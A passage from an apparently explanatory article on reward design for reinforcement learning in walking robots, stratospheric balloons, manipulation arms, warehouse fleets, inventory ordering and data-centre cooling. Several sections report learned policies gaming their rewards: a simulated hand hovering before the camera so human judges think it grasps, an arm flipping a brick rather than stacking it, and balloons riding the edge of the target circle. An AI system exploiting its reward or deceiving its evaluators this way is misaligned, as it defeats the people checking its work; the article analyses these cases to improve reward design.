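Here $a$ is the robot's measured acceleration and $g$ is the target, both smoothed in the same way over a fraction of a second, and $a_{\max}$ is the largest acceleration allowed. A robot that stands still has $a=0$ and receives zero reward, and the reward is highest when $a=g$.

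Acceleration is also zero at a steady walking speed, so they add a second term for holding the right speed. It resembles the φ used for ANYmal, except that the tolerance grows with the commanded speed. This removes the weakness at low speeds, because once the target speed has reached the command, a robot that stands still earns only exp(−4), or about 0.02, whatever the command.

In simulation, two humanoid models commanded to walk at 0.5 metres per second learned to walk at 0.48 after 12 to 14 minutes' worth of practice. Bohlinger and Peters did not compare their reward with a standard one. The speed-up they measured came from stiffer control of the joints and from mirroring each recorded movement left to right, which gave the learner more data from the same practice.

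### Why simulated weights can fail on hardware

Bohlinger and Peters chose acceleration because a real robot has difficulty measuring its own speed. A simulator provides the exact speed at every step, but a real robot needs external tracking cameras or a carefully calibrated estimate, which can lag or read too low. An inertial measurement unit, a small onboard sensor, measures acceleration directly. Their simulated sensor, however, had no noise or bias. On a real robot, small measurement errors add up when the software converts acceleration into speed, and Bohlinger and Peters expect this to affect the term for holding speed.

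Most teams avoid the measurement problem by training entirely in simulation and copying the finished policy to the robot, which then needs no reward. The policy still reflects the compromise set by the reward weights, but that compromise was made for a simulated machine. ANYmal's motors, for example, contain springs and are hard to model. If a simulator overstates the torque by 40%, a penalty on squared torque roughly doubles, and weights that would suit the real machine may make the simulated one move too slowly. Likewise, a penalty on jerky commands may be large enough when simulated motors respond instantly but too small when real ones respond late.

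The sensing differed too, as ANYmal's laser scanner produced a much poorer map of the ground ahead than the one in simulation. Rudin and colleagues found that the resulting problems occurred mainly at high speed, so they limited the commanded speed on the real robot to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in their simulated obstacle tests.

Weights do not always carry over between robots either. Rudin and colleagues' reward worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one with an arm on its back, but for the much lighter Unitree A1 they reduced the torque penalty and changed the control settings. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design* explains that Asimov, the humanoid Menlo develops, needs stronger stability penalties than many humanoids because of its narrow stance. Menlo also penalises foot forces above about 350 newtons, partly to prevent stamping from damaging the robot.

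The usual remedy is to vary the simulation so that the policy can't depend on any one version of it. Rudin and colleagues changed the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robot every ten seconds. Seo and colleagues also varied the robot's mass, the response of its joints and the delay before an action took effect. This variation makes the task harder to learn, and the engineers still have to discover what they left out. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team trains a policy, tries it on the robot, finds a mismatch, corrects the simulator and trains again. Training times of 15 or 20 minutes are valuable mainly because a team may have to repeat this cycle many times.

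### Fewer terms, or a recording to follow

According to Seo and colleagues, rewards for humanoids often had more than 20 terms by 2025. Each extra term adds a weight to tune, and changing one weight can upset the balance among the rest. Their walking reward has fewer than ten terms, and they add one only when the robot needs it. The robot gets rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a set height, and staying up. It gets penalties for leaning, straying far from its normal posture, turning or crossing its feet, and abruptly changing the commands it outputs.

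The list has no separate torque penalty, which removes one common reason for the robot to stand still. It also has no air-time term, because the target height for the foot already makes the robot step. Nearly the same list worked for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and for three training algorithms. The team trained a walking policy in 15 minutes on a single graphics card and ran policies on both real robots. A fifth of the commands in training were for zero speed, because operators sometimes want the robot to stand.

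The reward can be shorter still if the robot copies a recorded movement. Engineers take a recording of a person, convert it to the robot's proportions, and reward the policy at each moment for being close to the recorded pose. *OmniRetarget* (2025) uses five reward terms for this, and its policies ran on a real humanoid without further training. Older imitation rewards needed many more terms, such as rules for how long a foot should touch the ground, because the converted recordings contained errors that the robot shouldn't copy. *OmniRetarget* corrects the recordings instead, preserving contacts with objects and the ground.

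This moves much of the design work from the reward into the data. Someone has to record and clean up the movement, and the robot is then rewarded for matching it whether or not it suits the situation. That is what the operator wants for a dance. Seo and colleagues used a similar reward to train a real G1 to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes, and to lift a box. A recording is less help on a building site, where the next step depends on where somebody left a plank. Because tuning by hand is tedious, researchers have also tried having language models write the terms.

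### Loon: keeping a balloon in range

A robot's reward can be short. Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engine to push them sideways, so they steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep each balloon within 50 kilometres of a ground station.

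Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, restate the part of the reward that depends on position. DeepLearning.AI's *how to drive a balloon* gives the distances. If $d$ is the distance from the station in kilometres, the reward is

$$r(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d<50\\[4pt] 0.4\times 2^{-(d-50)/100} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

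A balloon just outside the circle earns 0.4, one at 150 kilometres earns 0.2, and one at 250 kilometres earns 0.1. Because the reward falls gradually outside the circle, a distant balloon earns more as it gets closer, which it would not if every position outside earned zero. The sudden drop at the edge keeps a near miss from earning almost as much as success. Without the factor of 0.4 that creates this drop, a balloon could stay at 60 kilometres forever and collect 0.93 per step, instead of 0.37, while providing no reliable connection.

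The operator's own measure is simpler and is the proportion of time that the balloon spends within 50 kilometres of its target. The Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator based on this work, scores controllers the same way. Loon's older hand-designed controller, StationSeeker, averaged 40.5% on this measure, according to AI Business.

The balloon also has to manage its power. Sinking requires a pump, which runs on solar panels by day and batteries by night, while rising only requires letting air out and uses almost no energy. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* describes agents that learned to descend in the afternoon, when power was plentiful, and so stored energy for the night. No designer had to reward this separately. The agents found it through training, as the CoastRunners agent found the lagoon, but here the unexpected plan helped the operator.

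In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon with a learned controller beside one using StationSeeker over Peru, as the company recounts in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Bellemare and colleagues then compared the two controllers for 39 days in a controlled experiment over the Pacific, where both faced real winds and forecast errors. According to DeepLearning.AI, the learned controller stayed on target 7% more often and used 4 watts less power.

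The result supports the reward, but it doesn't show that the policy was the best possible. Bellemare and colleagues argued that forecast errors and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) challenges that view with a planner that repeatedly computes a route from a model of the balloon and the wind. In simulation, the planner spent 24% more time in range than Loon's learned controller, an extra 1.8 hours a day. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in real flight, but the learned controller evidently could have done better in simulation.

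Saunders and colleagues found a weakness in the reward when they used it for simulated latex balloons, a cheaper type. Every point inside the circle earns 1, so staying near the centre earns no more than staying near the edge. Their balloons learned to travel around the edge, where a slight change in the wind could carry them out. The researchers replaced the flat 1 with a reward that falls from about 1 at the centre to just over 0.7 at the edge.

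On the winds used in training, both policies spent about 45 steps per flight in range. On a month of unseen winds, the policy trained with the flat reward averaged 14.1 steps and the one trained with the sloping reward averaged 23.2. Saunders and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They describe the edge-following as reward hacking, which stretches the term slightly, since the balloon really was in range and the operator would have had no complaint about the training flights. The flat reward was at fault because it gave no credit for a margin of safety.

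### Recognising success

Distances are less useful for manipulation, in which robot arms and hands handle objects. It is hard to say, for example, how far a crumpled shirt is from being folded. Designers therefore often use a sparse reward for success, which requires a way to detect when the task is finished. This success detector, whose mistakes become errors in the reward, may be a sensor in the gripper, a program that classifies camera images, or a person who watches.

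Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face once the hand had let go. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick is on the blue one, but it is also about that high when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it. The measurement was accurate and would have correctly identified a stacked brick in any ordinary attempt at the task.

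A human judge can be wrong in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots from people's judgements of short video clips. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges could not tell from the flat picture how far the hand was from the object. The team then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

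In both cases, the designers could have tested their detector on hundreds of ordinary attempts and found nothing wrong. Suppose a camera program wrongly accepts one failed grasp in fifty. Mistakes scattered at random only add noise, but if they all come from one odd hand position, a policy that learns this position will pass every time without lifting anything. Designers can't tell which case applies from an error rate measured before training.

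### What real robots learn from: π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trains its π∗0.6 system partly on real robots at work. The system is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the same reward for every task:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

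A successful attempt therefore returns minus the number of steps it took, so quicker successes score higher. The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large. Suppose for simplicity that each step lasts one second, and that the robot can either make an espresso in 150 seconds, for a return of about −150, or drop the coffee holder after 10 seconds and fail. Dropping the holder returns about −110 if $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 100, which is better than making the coffee, but about −1,010 if $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 1,000.

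Human raters act as the detector. They judge each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combines their answers into a single label of success or failure. This avoids writing a rule for what a well-folded shirt looks like, but a person has to watch each attempt.

Training starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The robot then attempts a task repeatedly, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns from the labelled attempts to predict how many steps remain before success. If a few seconds of movement improve this prediction by more than a set amount, the software marks those actions as good, and otherwise as bad. The policy learns from all the actions together with their marks. When the robot is deployed, the software prompts the policy to produce actions of the kind marked good. The second network turns a success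 or failure label at the end of a long task into feedback on each part of it, which is one way to solve the credit assignment problem.

The software always marks human corrections as good, whatever the prediction. The final behaviour therefore reflects the operator's judgement through both the success labels and these corrections.

The evaluation covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Amin and colleagues compared the final system with a version trained on demonstrations but without practice on the task. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory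 used for packaging.

For T-shirts and shorts, the team left out the human corrections to test practice with the reward alone. Over two rounds of 300 attempts each, completions per hour rose by 50%. Most of the second round's gain was in speed, because the success rate was already over 90% after the first.

In another test, the team changed the definition of success. The earlier policy often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team now counted an attempt as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This method is convenient for an operator, who can change the reward by giving the raters a new instruction, without choosing new weights.

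People's labels determine both the reward and the published success rates, so a fault that the raters overlook would not show up in those rates. People must also reset the scene between attempts. Amin and colleagues would like to automate the labelling, corrections and resets. Replacing the raters with a program would reduce the labour that practice requires, but the robot might then learn to satisfy the program without doing the task, as happened when the brick was turned upside down.

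### How far these robots have got

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey of systems that have worked outside simulation and rates each from 0 to 5. Level 0 is simulation only, and Levels 1 and 2 are laboratory tests. Level 3 is testing in confined real working conditions, Level 4 is testing in diverse ones, and Level 5 is use in a commercial product.

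Four-legged walking is the clearest commercial success. Tang and colleagues report that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have built learned controllers into their production robots. Most methods at Levels 3 and 4 train in simulation with dense, shaped rewards and transfer the policy directly to the robot. This works well for walking and navigation because the physics is relatively easy to simulate.

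Results in manipulation are more uneven. The same approach has worked for tasks where designers could write a dense reward in advance, such as grasping or assembling parts, but less often for varied work such as picking up and placing many kinds of object. Successes are much rarer for robots that interact with people, because it is prohibitively difficult both to simulate people accurately and to practise with real ones.

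The levels measure how mature a method is, not how many robots are in use. Tang and colleagues warn that the ratings are partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial. On their scale, Bohlinger and Peters's walking humanoids are at Level 0, while a robot that assembles boxes for a factory has reached at least confined working conditions. According to AI Business, Loon called its controller the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

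## Warehouses: dividing one business measure among many machines

A walking robot's reward depends mostly on its own movements. In a warehouse, dozens or hundreds of machines share the same aisles, and the operator cares mainly about what the whole building ships.

The usual main measure is the pick rate, the number of order lines that workers complete per hour. An order line is one product on a customer's order, with the quantity wanted. Operators also track late orders and the distance that people and vehicles travel, because travel wears out machines and tires staff. Safety also affects output. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* explains that after a jam or a collision, a firm may have to shut the whole warehouse for hours while staff fix the problem. The burden on human pickers is the hardest of these to measure, because the warehouse's records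 cover completed picks but leave out physical strain such as back pain.

The measures also conflict. A picker who waits for a full list before setting off walks less per item, but the first customer on the list waits longer.

### Why the building's total teaches one robot so little

Suppose 18 workers, some human and some robotic, pick 1,200 order lines an hour. A robot that saves ten seconds by finding a better route saves 1/6,480 of the hour's total working time, enough to pick less than a fifth of a line. The hourly total may rise or fall by dozens of lines because customers ordered different things, and it arrives only after every worker has made many more decisions. Credit assignment therefore has to account for the other machines as well as the robot's own earlier decisions.

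An alternative is to reward each robot for its own deliveries. This gives the robot quick, clear feedback, but it can learn the wrong behaviour as a result.

### Two robots and a short aisle

In a simple example, two robots, A and B, can each use a short aisle or a long route. A robot alone in the short aisle makes 10 deliveries an hour. Two robots there get in each other's way and make 12 between them, or 6 each. A robot on the long route makes 5, whether or not the other robot is there too. The table gives the results from robot A's side.

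| A's route | B's route | A's own deliveries | Total | Total without A | Total minus total without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 6 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Long | Short | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Short | Long | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Long | Long | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If A's reward is its own deliveries, the short aisle is better whatever B does (6 against 5 if B also takes it, 10 against 5 if B doesn't). The same is true for B, so both take the short aisle and the warehouse gets 12 deliveries an hour. It would get 15 if they split up.

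A shared reward gives each robot the total. If B takes the short aisle, A now earns 15 by taking the long route and 12 by joining B. If B takes the long route, A earns 15 in the short aisle and 10 by following B. A therefore earns more by choosing the route B doesn't take.

A difference reward gives each robot the total minus what the total would have been without it:

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

Here $G$ is the total and $G_{-i}$ is the total without robot $i$. With B in the short aisle, A earns 5 on the long route but only 2 in the aisle, because B makes four fewer deliveries when A is there, so this reward also favours splitting up. It always ranks a robot's options in the same order as the total does, because nothing the robot does can change $G_{-i}$. For example, moving A out of the crowded aisle raises both the total and A's reward by 3.

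OpenAI Five's "team spirit" formula mixes a player's own reward with the team's average. Under that formula, splitting would earn more reward here once the average has a weight above 0.4.

The shared reward is easy to calculate, but it becomes very noisy in a large fleet. Suppose the hourly deliveries of each of 100 robots typically vary by about 2 for unrelated reasons. If these variations are independent, the total varies by about 20, far more than the 3 deliveries that depend on robot A's choice. Robot A would need roughly 100 times as much experience to learn from the total as from a reward with only its own variation.

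A difference reward can remove most of this noise, because the other robots' luck appears in both totals and cancels. However, $G_{-i}$ is hard to find, because nobody can observe the same hour on a real floor with one robot missing. In a simulator, the designer can replay the hour without that robot, but 100 robots need 100 extra replays. An estimate that takes less computation can bring back the original problem. If the software uses B's actual 6 deliveries as the total without A, then A's difference reward in the crowded aisle is 12 − 6 = 6, which is again the number of deliveries A made itself.

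Neither reward determines which robot should move. If both leave the short aisle at once, the total drops to 10 and both have a reason to return. Researchers often avoid this by letting one central policy or planner coordinate the fleet.

### A reward for one picker, with a dial

With only one machine, there is no credit to divide, but the designer still has to reward decisions before the order is complete. Mahmoudinazlou, Sobhanan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations*, trained a single automated picker that collects items while new orders keep arriving. At each decision, it can move along an aisle, move to the next aisle, wait, or unload at the depot. Its reward is

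$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it waits away from the depot}\\[3pt] \alpha R\times\text{items unloaded} & \text{if it unloads at the depot}\\[3pt] R\times\text{items picked up}-\text{storage locations passed} & \text{if it moves}\end{cases}$$

$R$ is the value of an item, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much unloading counts compared with picking up.

In the paper's example, $R$ is 8, α is 0.5, and the picker can carry 10 items. It reaches the depot with room for 7 more, so it unloads 3 items and earns 8 × 3 × 0.5 = 12. If α were 1, it would earn 24. In another example, the picker passes 7 storage locations and collects 2 items, for a reward of 16 − 7 = 9.

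An order counts as complete only when the item reaches the depot, so the reward for picking up the item is a shaping reward. Unlike the bicycle rider, the picker can't collect this reward in a loop, because it can't put an item back.

Mahmoudinazlou and colleagues tested the policy against several routing rules in simulated eight-hour shifts, in a warehouse with ten aisles and a picker that carried up to 20 items. At the busiest setting, 0.09 orders per second, the average time to complete an order was about 2,710 seconds under the best rule and 513 under the learned policy. The share of orders left unfulfilled fell from 18.3% to 1.8%. At 0.02 orders per second or fewer, a simple rule of setting off as soon as an order arrived was faster than any of the learned policies. The rules had to group orders first come, first served, while the learned policy could collect whatever was nearby, so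 some of its advantage may come from that freedom.

A more serious problem is that the picker could not have travelled as far as reported at its stated speed. Reported travel per completed order rose from about 8 metres to 47. At 0.09 orders per second, about 2,590 orders arrive in an eight-hour shift, and completing 98% of them at 47 metres each would take about 120 kilometres of travel. At one metre per second, the picker could cover at most 28.8 kilometres. Either the travel figures are wrong or the simulated picker moved faster than stated, in which case the gains in completion time are doubtful as well.

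At all four order rates used in training, an α of 0.1 also led to more reported travel and slower orders than an α of 1, although a low α should reduce travel by encouraging the picker to fill up before returning to the depot. At 0.02 orders per second, for example, travel was 56 metres per order against 40, and completion took 122 seconds against 87. If any error in the travel figures is only one of scale, an operator who lowered α to reduce travel would have increased it. The reward already deducts one point for each location passed, and raising that penalty would discourage travel more directly than lowering α, which reduces the reward for unloading.

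### Robots and human pickers

Dematic, which makes warehouse equipment, worked with the University of Edinburgh on the harder case of many workers of different kinds. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, simulated warehouses where human pickers take items from the shelves and robotic vehicles carry them. A picker and a vehicle have to meet at the right shelf at the right time. The aim is the highest pick rate, but the reward consists of small payments to each worker:

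| Event | Picker receives | Vehicle receives |
|---|---|---|
| Picker puts an item on the vehicle | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Vehicle delivers a finished order | 0 | +0.1 |
| Each time step | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The table doesn't include the pick rate, but the rewards add up to something close to it. A simulated run ends when the workers have completed all 80 orders. If these contain 400 lines, the rewards for picking and delivery total 400 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.1 = 88, however the workers behave. The smallest warehouse has 4 pickers and 8 vehicles, so the team loses 0.12 at each step. A run of 400 steps therefore returns 88 − 48 = 40 before discounting, and a run of 300 steps returns 52. The team can increase its return only by finishing sooner, which raises the pick rate.

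This holds for the team's total but not for each worker. A picker can still gain 0.1 by reaching an item that a better-placed colleague could have picked. Krnjaic and colleagues limit this by barring pickers from choosing a location that another picker is already travelling to.

They also add a manager, a separate policy that observes the positions of all the workers and the orders in progress. The manager assigns each worker to a zone of the warehouse, the worker's own policy chooses a shelf within the zone, and a standard route planner finds the way there. The manager's reward is the sum of the rewards the workers receive while carrying out its assignments. Each worker learns from its own reward, which is less noisy than the shared one.

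In the four layouts with walking pickers, the best learned method had a pick rate 11% to 19% higher than the better of two industry rules. One rule has vehicles follow a picker round the warehouse, and the other keeps each picker in a fixed zone. In the largest single building, the learned workers picked 1,371 lines an hour, compared with 1,230 under the better rule. The manager helped most in large warehouses, but in the smallest one, workers did slightly better without it. In a second simulator, where vehicles bring containers to people at fixed stations, the gain over a third rule was 27% to 28%.

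All of these results come from simulation, where the human pickers are also simulated and go wherever the policy sends them. The reward does not distinguish an hour of walking from an hour of standing, and it has no term for heavy lifting, so a policy could raise the pick rate by making people walk much further. Krnjaic and colleagues leave travel distance and energy use to future work, and note that both affect employees' welfare. An operator could add a penalty for walking or limit it using the constraint methods common in data centres.

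### Right of way: the MIT and Symbotic system

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic, avoid dividing the reward by training one policy for the whole fleet. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, they use that policy only to decide which robots have right of way.

The policy receives each robot's shortest path to its goals and ranks all the robots by priority. A conventional planner then routes the robots in that order, planning each route around the ones already set. It plans 20 steps ahead, the robots carry out 5 of them, and the policy ranks the robots again. If the planner can't find a route for every robot, a repair procedure makes some robots wait so that none collide. The policy therefore can't speed up deliveries by letting robots collide, whatever the reward.

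After each round, the policy receives one number for all $N$ robots:

$$R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i+1000\,c_i+1000\,s_i\right)$$

For robot $i$, $d_i$ is its average distance from its goals, $c_i$ is 1 if all its planned moves for the next 5 steps are waits, and $s_i$ is 1 if the planner found no workable route for it. Otherwise, $c_i$ and $s_i$ are 0. Suppose 100 robots have an average distance of 30 squares, 4 of them are stalled, and 2 others have no route. The reward is −(3,000 + 4,000 + 2,000)/100 = −90. Getting the 4 stalled robots moving would improve it by 40, more than the 30 gained by moving every robot to its goal. Zheng and colleagues found that smaller penalties slowed training and much larger ones added little.

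The formula uses distance as an imperfect proxy for throughput, the number of goals that the robots reach. When a robot reaches its goal, it gets a new one, so its distance can jump and the reward can fall just after a successful delivery. A policy that steered the robots directly might learn to keep them hovering beside their goals. Here, the planner always directs the robots towards their goals and the policy sets only the order, which makes this fault much harder to exploit.

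In simulation, the learned rankings raised throughput by an average of 25% over the same planner with random rankings. MIT News also reports 25% as the gain over traditional algorithms, but the paper's results against those algorithms vary widely. The gain was about 7% to 13% over WPPL, a planner that won a 2023 robot-routing competition. With 80 robots on a Symbotic-style layout, another search method achieved 20.8 deliveries per robot, compared with 18.4 for the learned system.

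An operator can also choose how many robots to run. When Zheng and colleagues compared each method at its best fleet size and planning distance, the learned system beat the strongest alternative by about 6% on an Amazon-style layout and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. Zheng told MIT News that even a 2% or 3% gain could have a huge impact in a giant warehouse.

The short-aisle problem appears in the Symbotic-style results. The learned system made about 1,470 deliveries in a run with 80 robots, but only about 1,360 with 120. The extra 40 robots reduced the other robots' deliveries by more than they delivered themselves.

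The layouts imitate real warehouses without copying their exact dimensions, and the tasks are random. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment". Symbotic funded the research.

### Buying stock, when the missing sales leave no record

A warehouse can pick only what its operator has bought. In *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a team mostly from Amazon trained a policy that decides each week how many units of each product to order. The reward for one product in one week is its cash flow:

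$$R_t=p_t\min(D_t,I_t)-c_t a_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the selling price, $D_t$ is the number of units customers want, $I_t$ is the stock available, $c_t$ is the cost of a unit, and $a_t$ is the number ordered. Suppose a product sells for 10 dollars and costs 6. There are 20 in stock, customers want 30, and the policy orders 15 more. The reward is 10 × 20 − 6 × 15 = 110 dollars. Ordering nothing would have earned more that week, 200 dollars, because the cost of an order is counted at once while the sales come later, after a variable delivery time. The policy learns to order only because training maximises the return over many weeks.

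Dividing credit between products is easier than dividing it between robots. Madeka and colleagues treat the reward for each product as unaffected by orders for the others, so the total reward minus the total without one product is just that product's cash flow. This fails when products compete for shelf space, unloading capacity or money. Madeka and colleagues set out such limits in an appendix and leave work on them for the future.

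The main difficulty is that the reward is partly unobservable. If the records for a past week show 20 units in stock and 20 sold, the retailer knows how much cash came in but not whether customers wanted 20 units or 60. The retailer therefore can't tell from the records whether a new policy that stocked 50 would have sold 20, 50 or something in between. Surveys cited in the paper suggest that only 15% to 23% of customers will delay a purchase when an item is out of stock, so most of the missed sales are not made up later.

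If the designers treated sales as demand, the policy would learn from these weeks that extra stock never sells. It would order too little, run out more often, and produce new records that seemed to confirm the low demand.

Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. They multiply the number of visits while the item was out of stock by the usual share of visits that lead to a purchase. If 2% of visits normally lead to a purchase, and the page had 500 visits after the item sold out, the estimate is 10 lost sales. Demand for that week becomes 20 + 10 = 30. The reward now depends on the assumption that people who found the item unavailable would have bought it as often as other visitors. The estimate would also miss anyone who never reached the page, for example because the shop's search results ranked unavailable items lower.

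With demand filled in, the team could replay past weeks as a simulator. They assumed that a retailer's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times, so the same history can test any ordering policy. Because the formulas for cash and stock are known, the learning algorithm can also calculate how a slightly larger order would change the return, without trying random orders.

The team trained on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested on the last 19 weeks of the data. Starting from stock levels set by a standard ordering rule, the best learned policy earned 79% of what perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. The standard rule earned 65%, and a fairly simple adjustment raised that to 74%.

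They then ran a 26-week live trial, randomly assigning 10,000 products to either the learned policy or the existing production system of what they describe as one of the world's largest supply chains. The learned policy held about 12% less stock (±6 percentage points), with no statistically significant change in revenue. This is stronger evidence than any of the simulated picking or routing results, but the trial could have missed a small loss of revenue. The team also reported stock and revenue rather than the discounted cash flow that the policy was trained to maximise.

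In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) later applied the same learning algorithm to perishable goods and to products with two suppliers, using only records that a retailer would have in practice. They also built known features of good ordering policies into the neural network to improve its results and make its decisions easier to interpret.

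Alibaba has gone further in deployment. By October 2025, its algorithm was managing replenishment for all the products in its business-to-consumer sales, according to *DeepStock* (2026). The paper describes reinforcement learning's wider record in inventory control as mixed, partly because standard methods produce orders that people find hard to interpret. *DeepStock* therefore guides the policy towards the traditional approach of ordering up to a target stock level. Madeka and colleagues had let their policy choose order quantities freely, because ordering up to a target is known to be suboptimal when unmet demand is lost and delivery times vary.

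## Data centres: minimising energy within limits

A data centre operator can meter the main quantity, electricity, whereas Amazon's researchers had to estimate missing sales. Most of the reward design work goes into the limits on temperature, pressure and equipment use, which the operator will not break to save money.

### How the cooling works

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical data centre, air-cooling units blow cold air into the server room and use cold water to cool the air that returns. The warmed water flows back to chillers, large refrigeration machines that pass the heat to cooling towers outdoors. Cooling takes 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, according to Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

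Engineers control the plant through setpoints, which are targets such as 45°F (about 7°C) for the water leaving a chiller. A simple local controller adjusts the machine until a sensor shows that value. A rule-based program decides which machines run and what setpoints they get. Learned systems usually take over this program's decisions and leave the local controllers unchanged, so the operator can return to the old rules at any time.

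Fixed rules leave room for improvement because the machines affect one another. Cooling towers that work harder use more power, but they also send colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the heat load and the number of machines running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in data from one plant, one chiller used less power than two when the plant had to remove about 700 kW of heat, but more when it had to remove about 2,800 kW.

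### Which energy to count

Luo and colleagues call energy use a natural reward function for this work. The system can measure it every few minutes, always in the same units, and the readings add up to the total energy billed. If the reward is the negative of the energy used in each step, the designer also avoids much of the weight tuning that a walking robot needs.

Without limits, however, the best way to minimise energy is to switch the cooling plant off. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated cooling plant with practice tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest task, the system chooses how many chillers to run, and nothing depends on the temperature. The best choice is zero, and all three algorithms they tested learned it quickly.

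The designer must also decide which meters to include. Data centres usually report power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used for computing. A PUE of 1 would mean that every unit of electricity went to the computers, so lower is better. Suppose an operator saves on cooling by letting the server room get warmer, and the small fans inside the servers speed up in response:

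| | Cooler room | Warmer room |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, including server fans | 1,000 kW | 1,080 kW |
| Cooling power | 300 kW | 240 kW |
| Total power | 1,300 kW | 1,320 kW |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.22 |

PUE improves even though the building uses 20 kW more. Server fans sit inside the servers, so their extra power counts as computing and increases the denominator. A system trained to minimise PUE would therefore learn to warm the room.

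A ratio is useful to operators because total power rises when customers send more work to the servers, whatever the cooling system does. A reward based on total power would then fall even if the controller performed just as well. Dividing total power by the power the servers use removes most of this effect. It is safer to compare total power at times when the servers are doing the same amount of work, measured in jobs rather than kilowatts.

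### Adding the limits

Luo and colleagues write the whole problem as a maximisation with conditions attached. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y\quad\text{and}\quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{t+h})\le u$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_t$ is the negative of the energy used in step $t$. The system chooses the settings $a_t$, which must lie in the range from $x$ to $y$ inclusive. The function $c$ computes one quantity, such as the highest water temperature, from the sensor readings $s$ over the next $h$ steps, and that quantity must stay at or below $u$.

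The software can check a setting before sending it to the plant, but it can only predict a future temperature, which depends on the weather and on what people and servers do next.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the designer still has to decide what the limits do during training and operation. Designers of cooling systems have used three methods:

| Method | Effect of a breach | What the designer must supply | How it can go wrong |
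|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The reward falls | A price for each breach | A large enough energy saving outweighs the price |
| Early ending | The episode stops | A reward that makes it worthwhile to continue | Stopping becomes the cheapest option |
| Filtering | The software removes the action before choosing | A model that predicts the effects of actions | The prediction is wrong, or no action remains |

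### A price for hot air

Zhan and colleagues used penalties in a working commercial data centre. Their system controls the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, which makes 22 settings for a room with 11 units. The reward is

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

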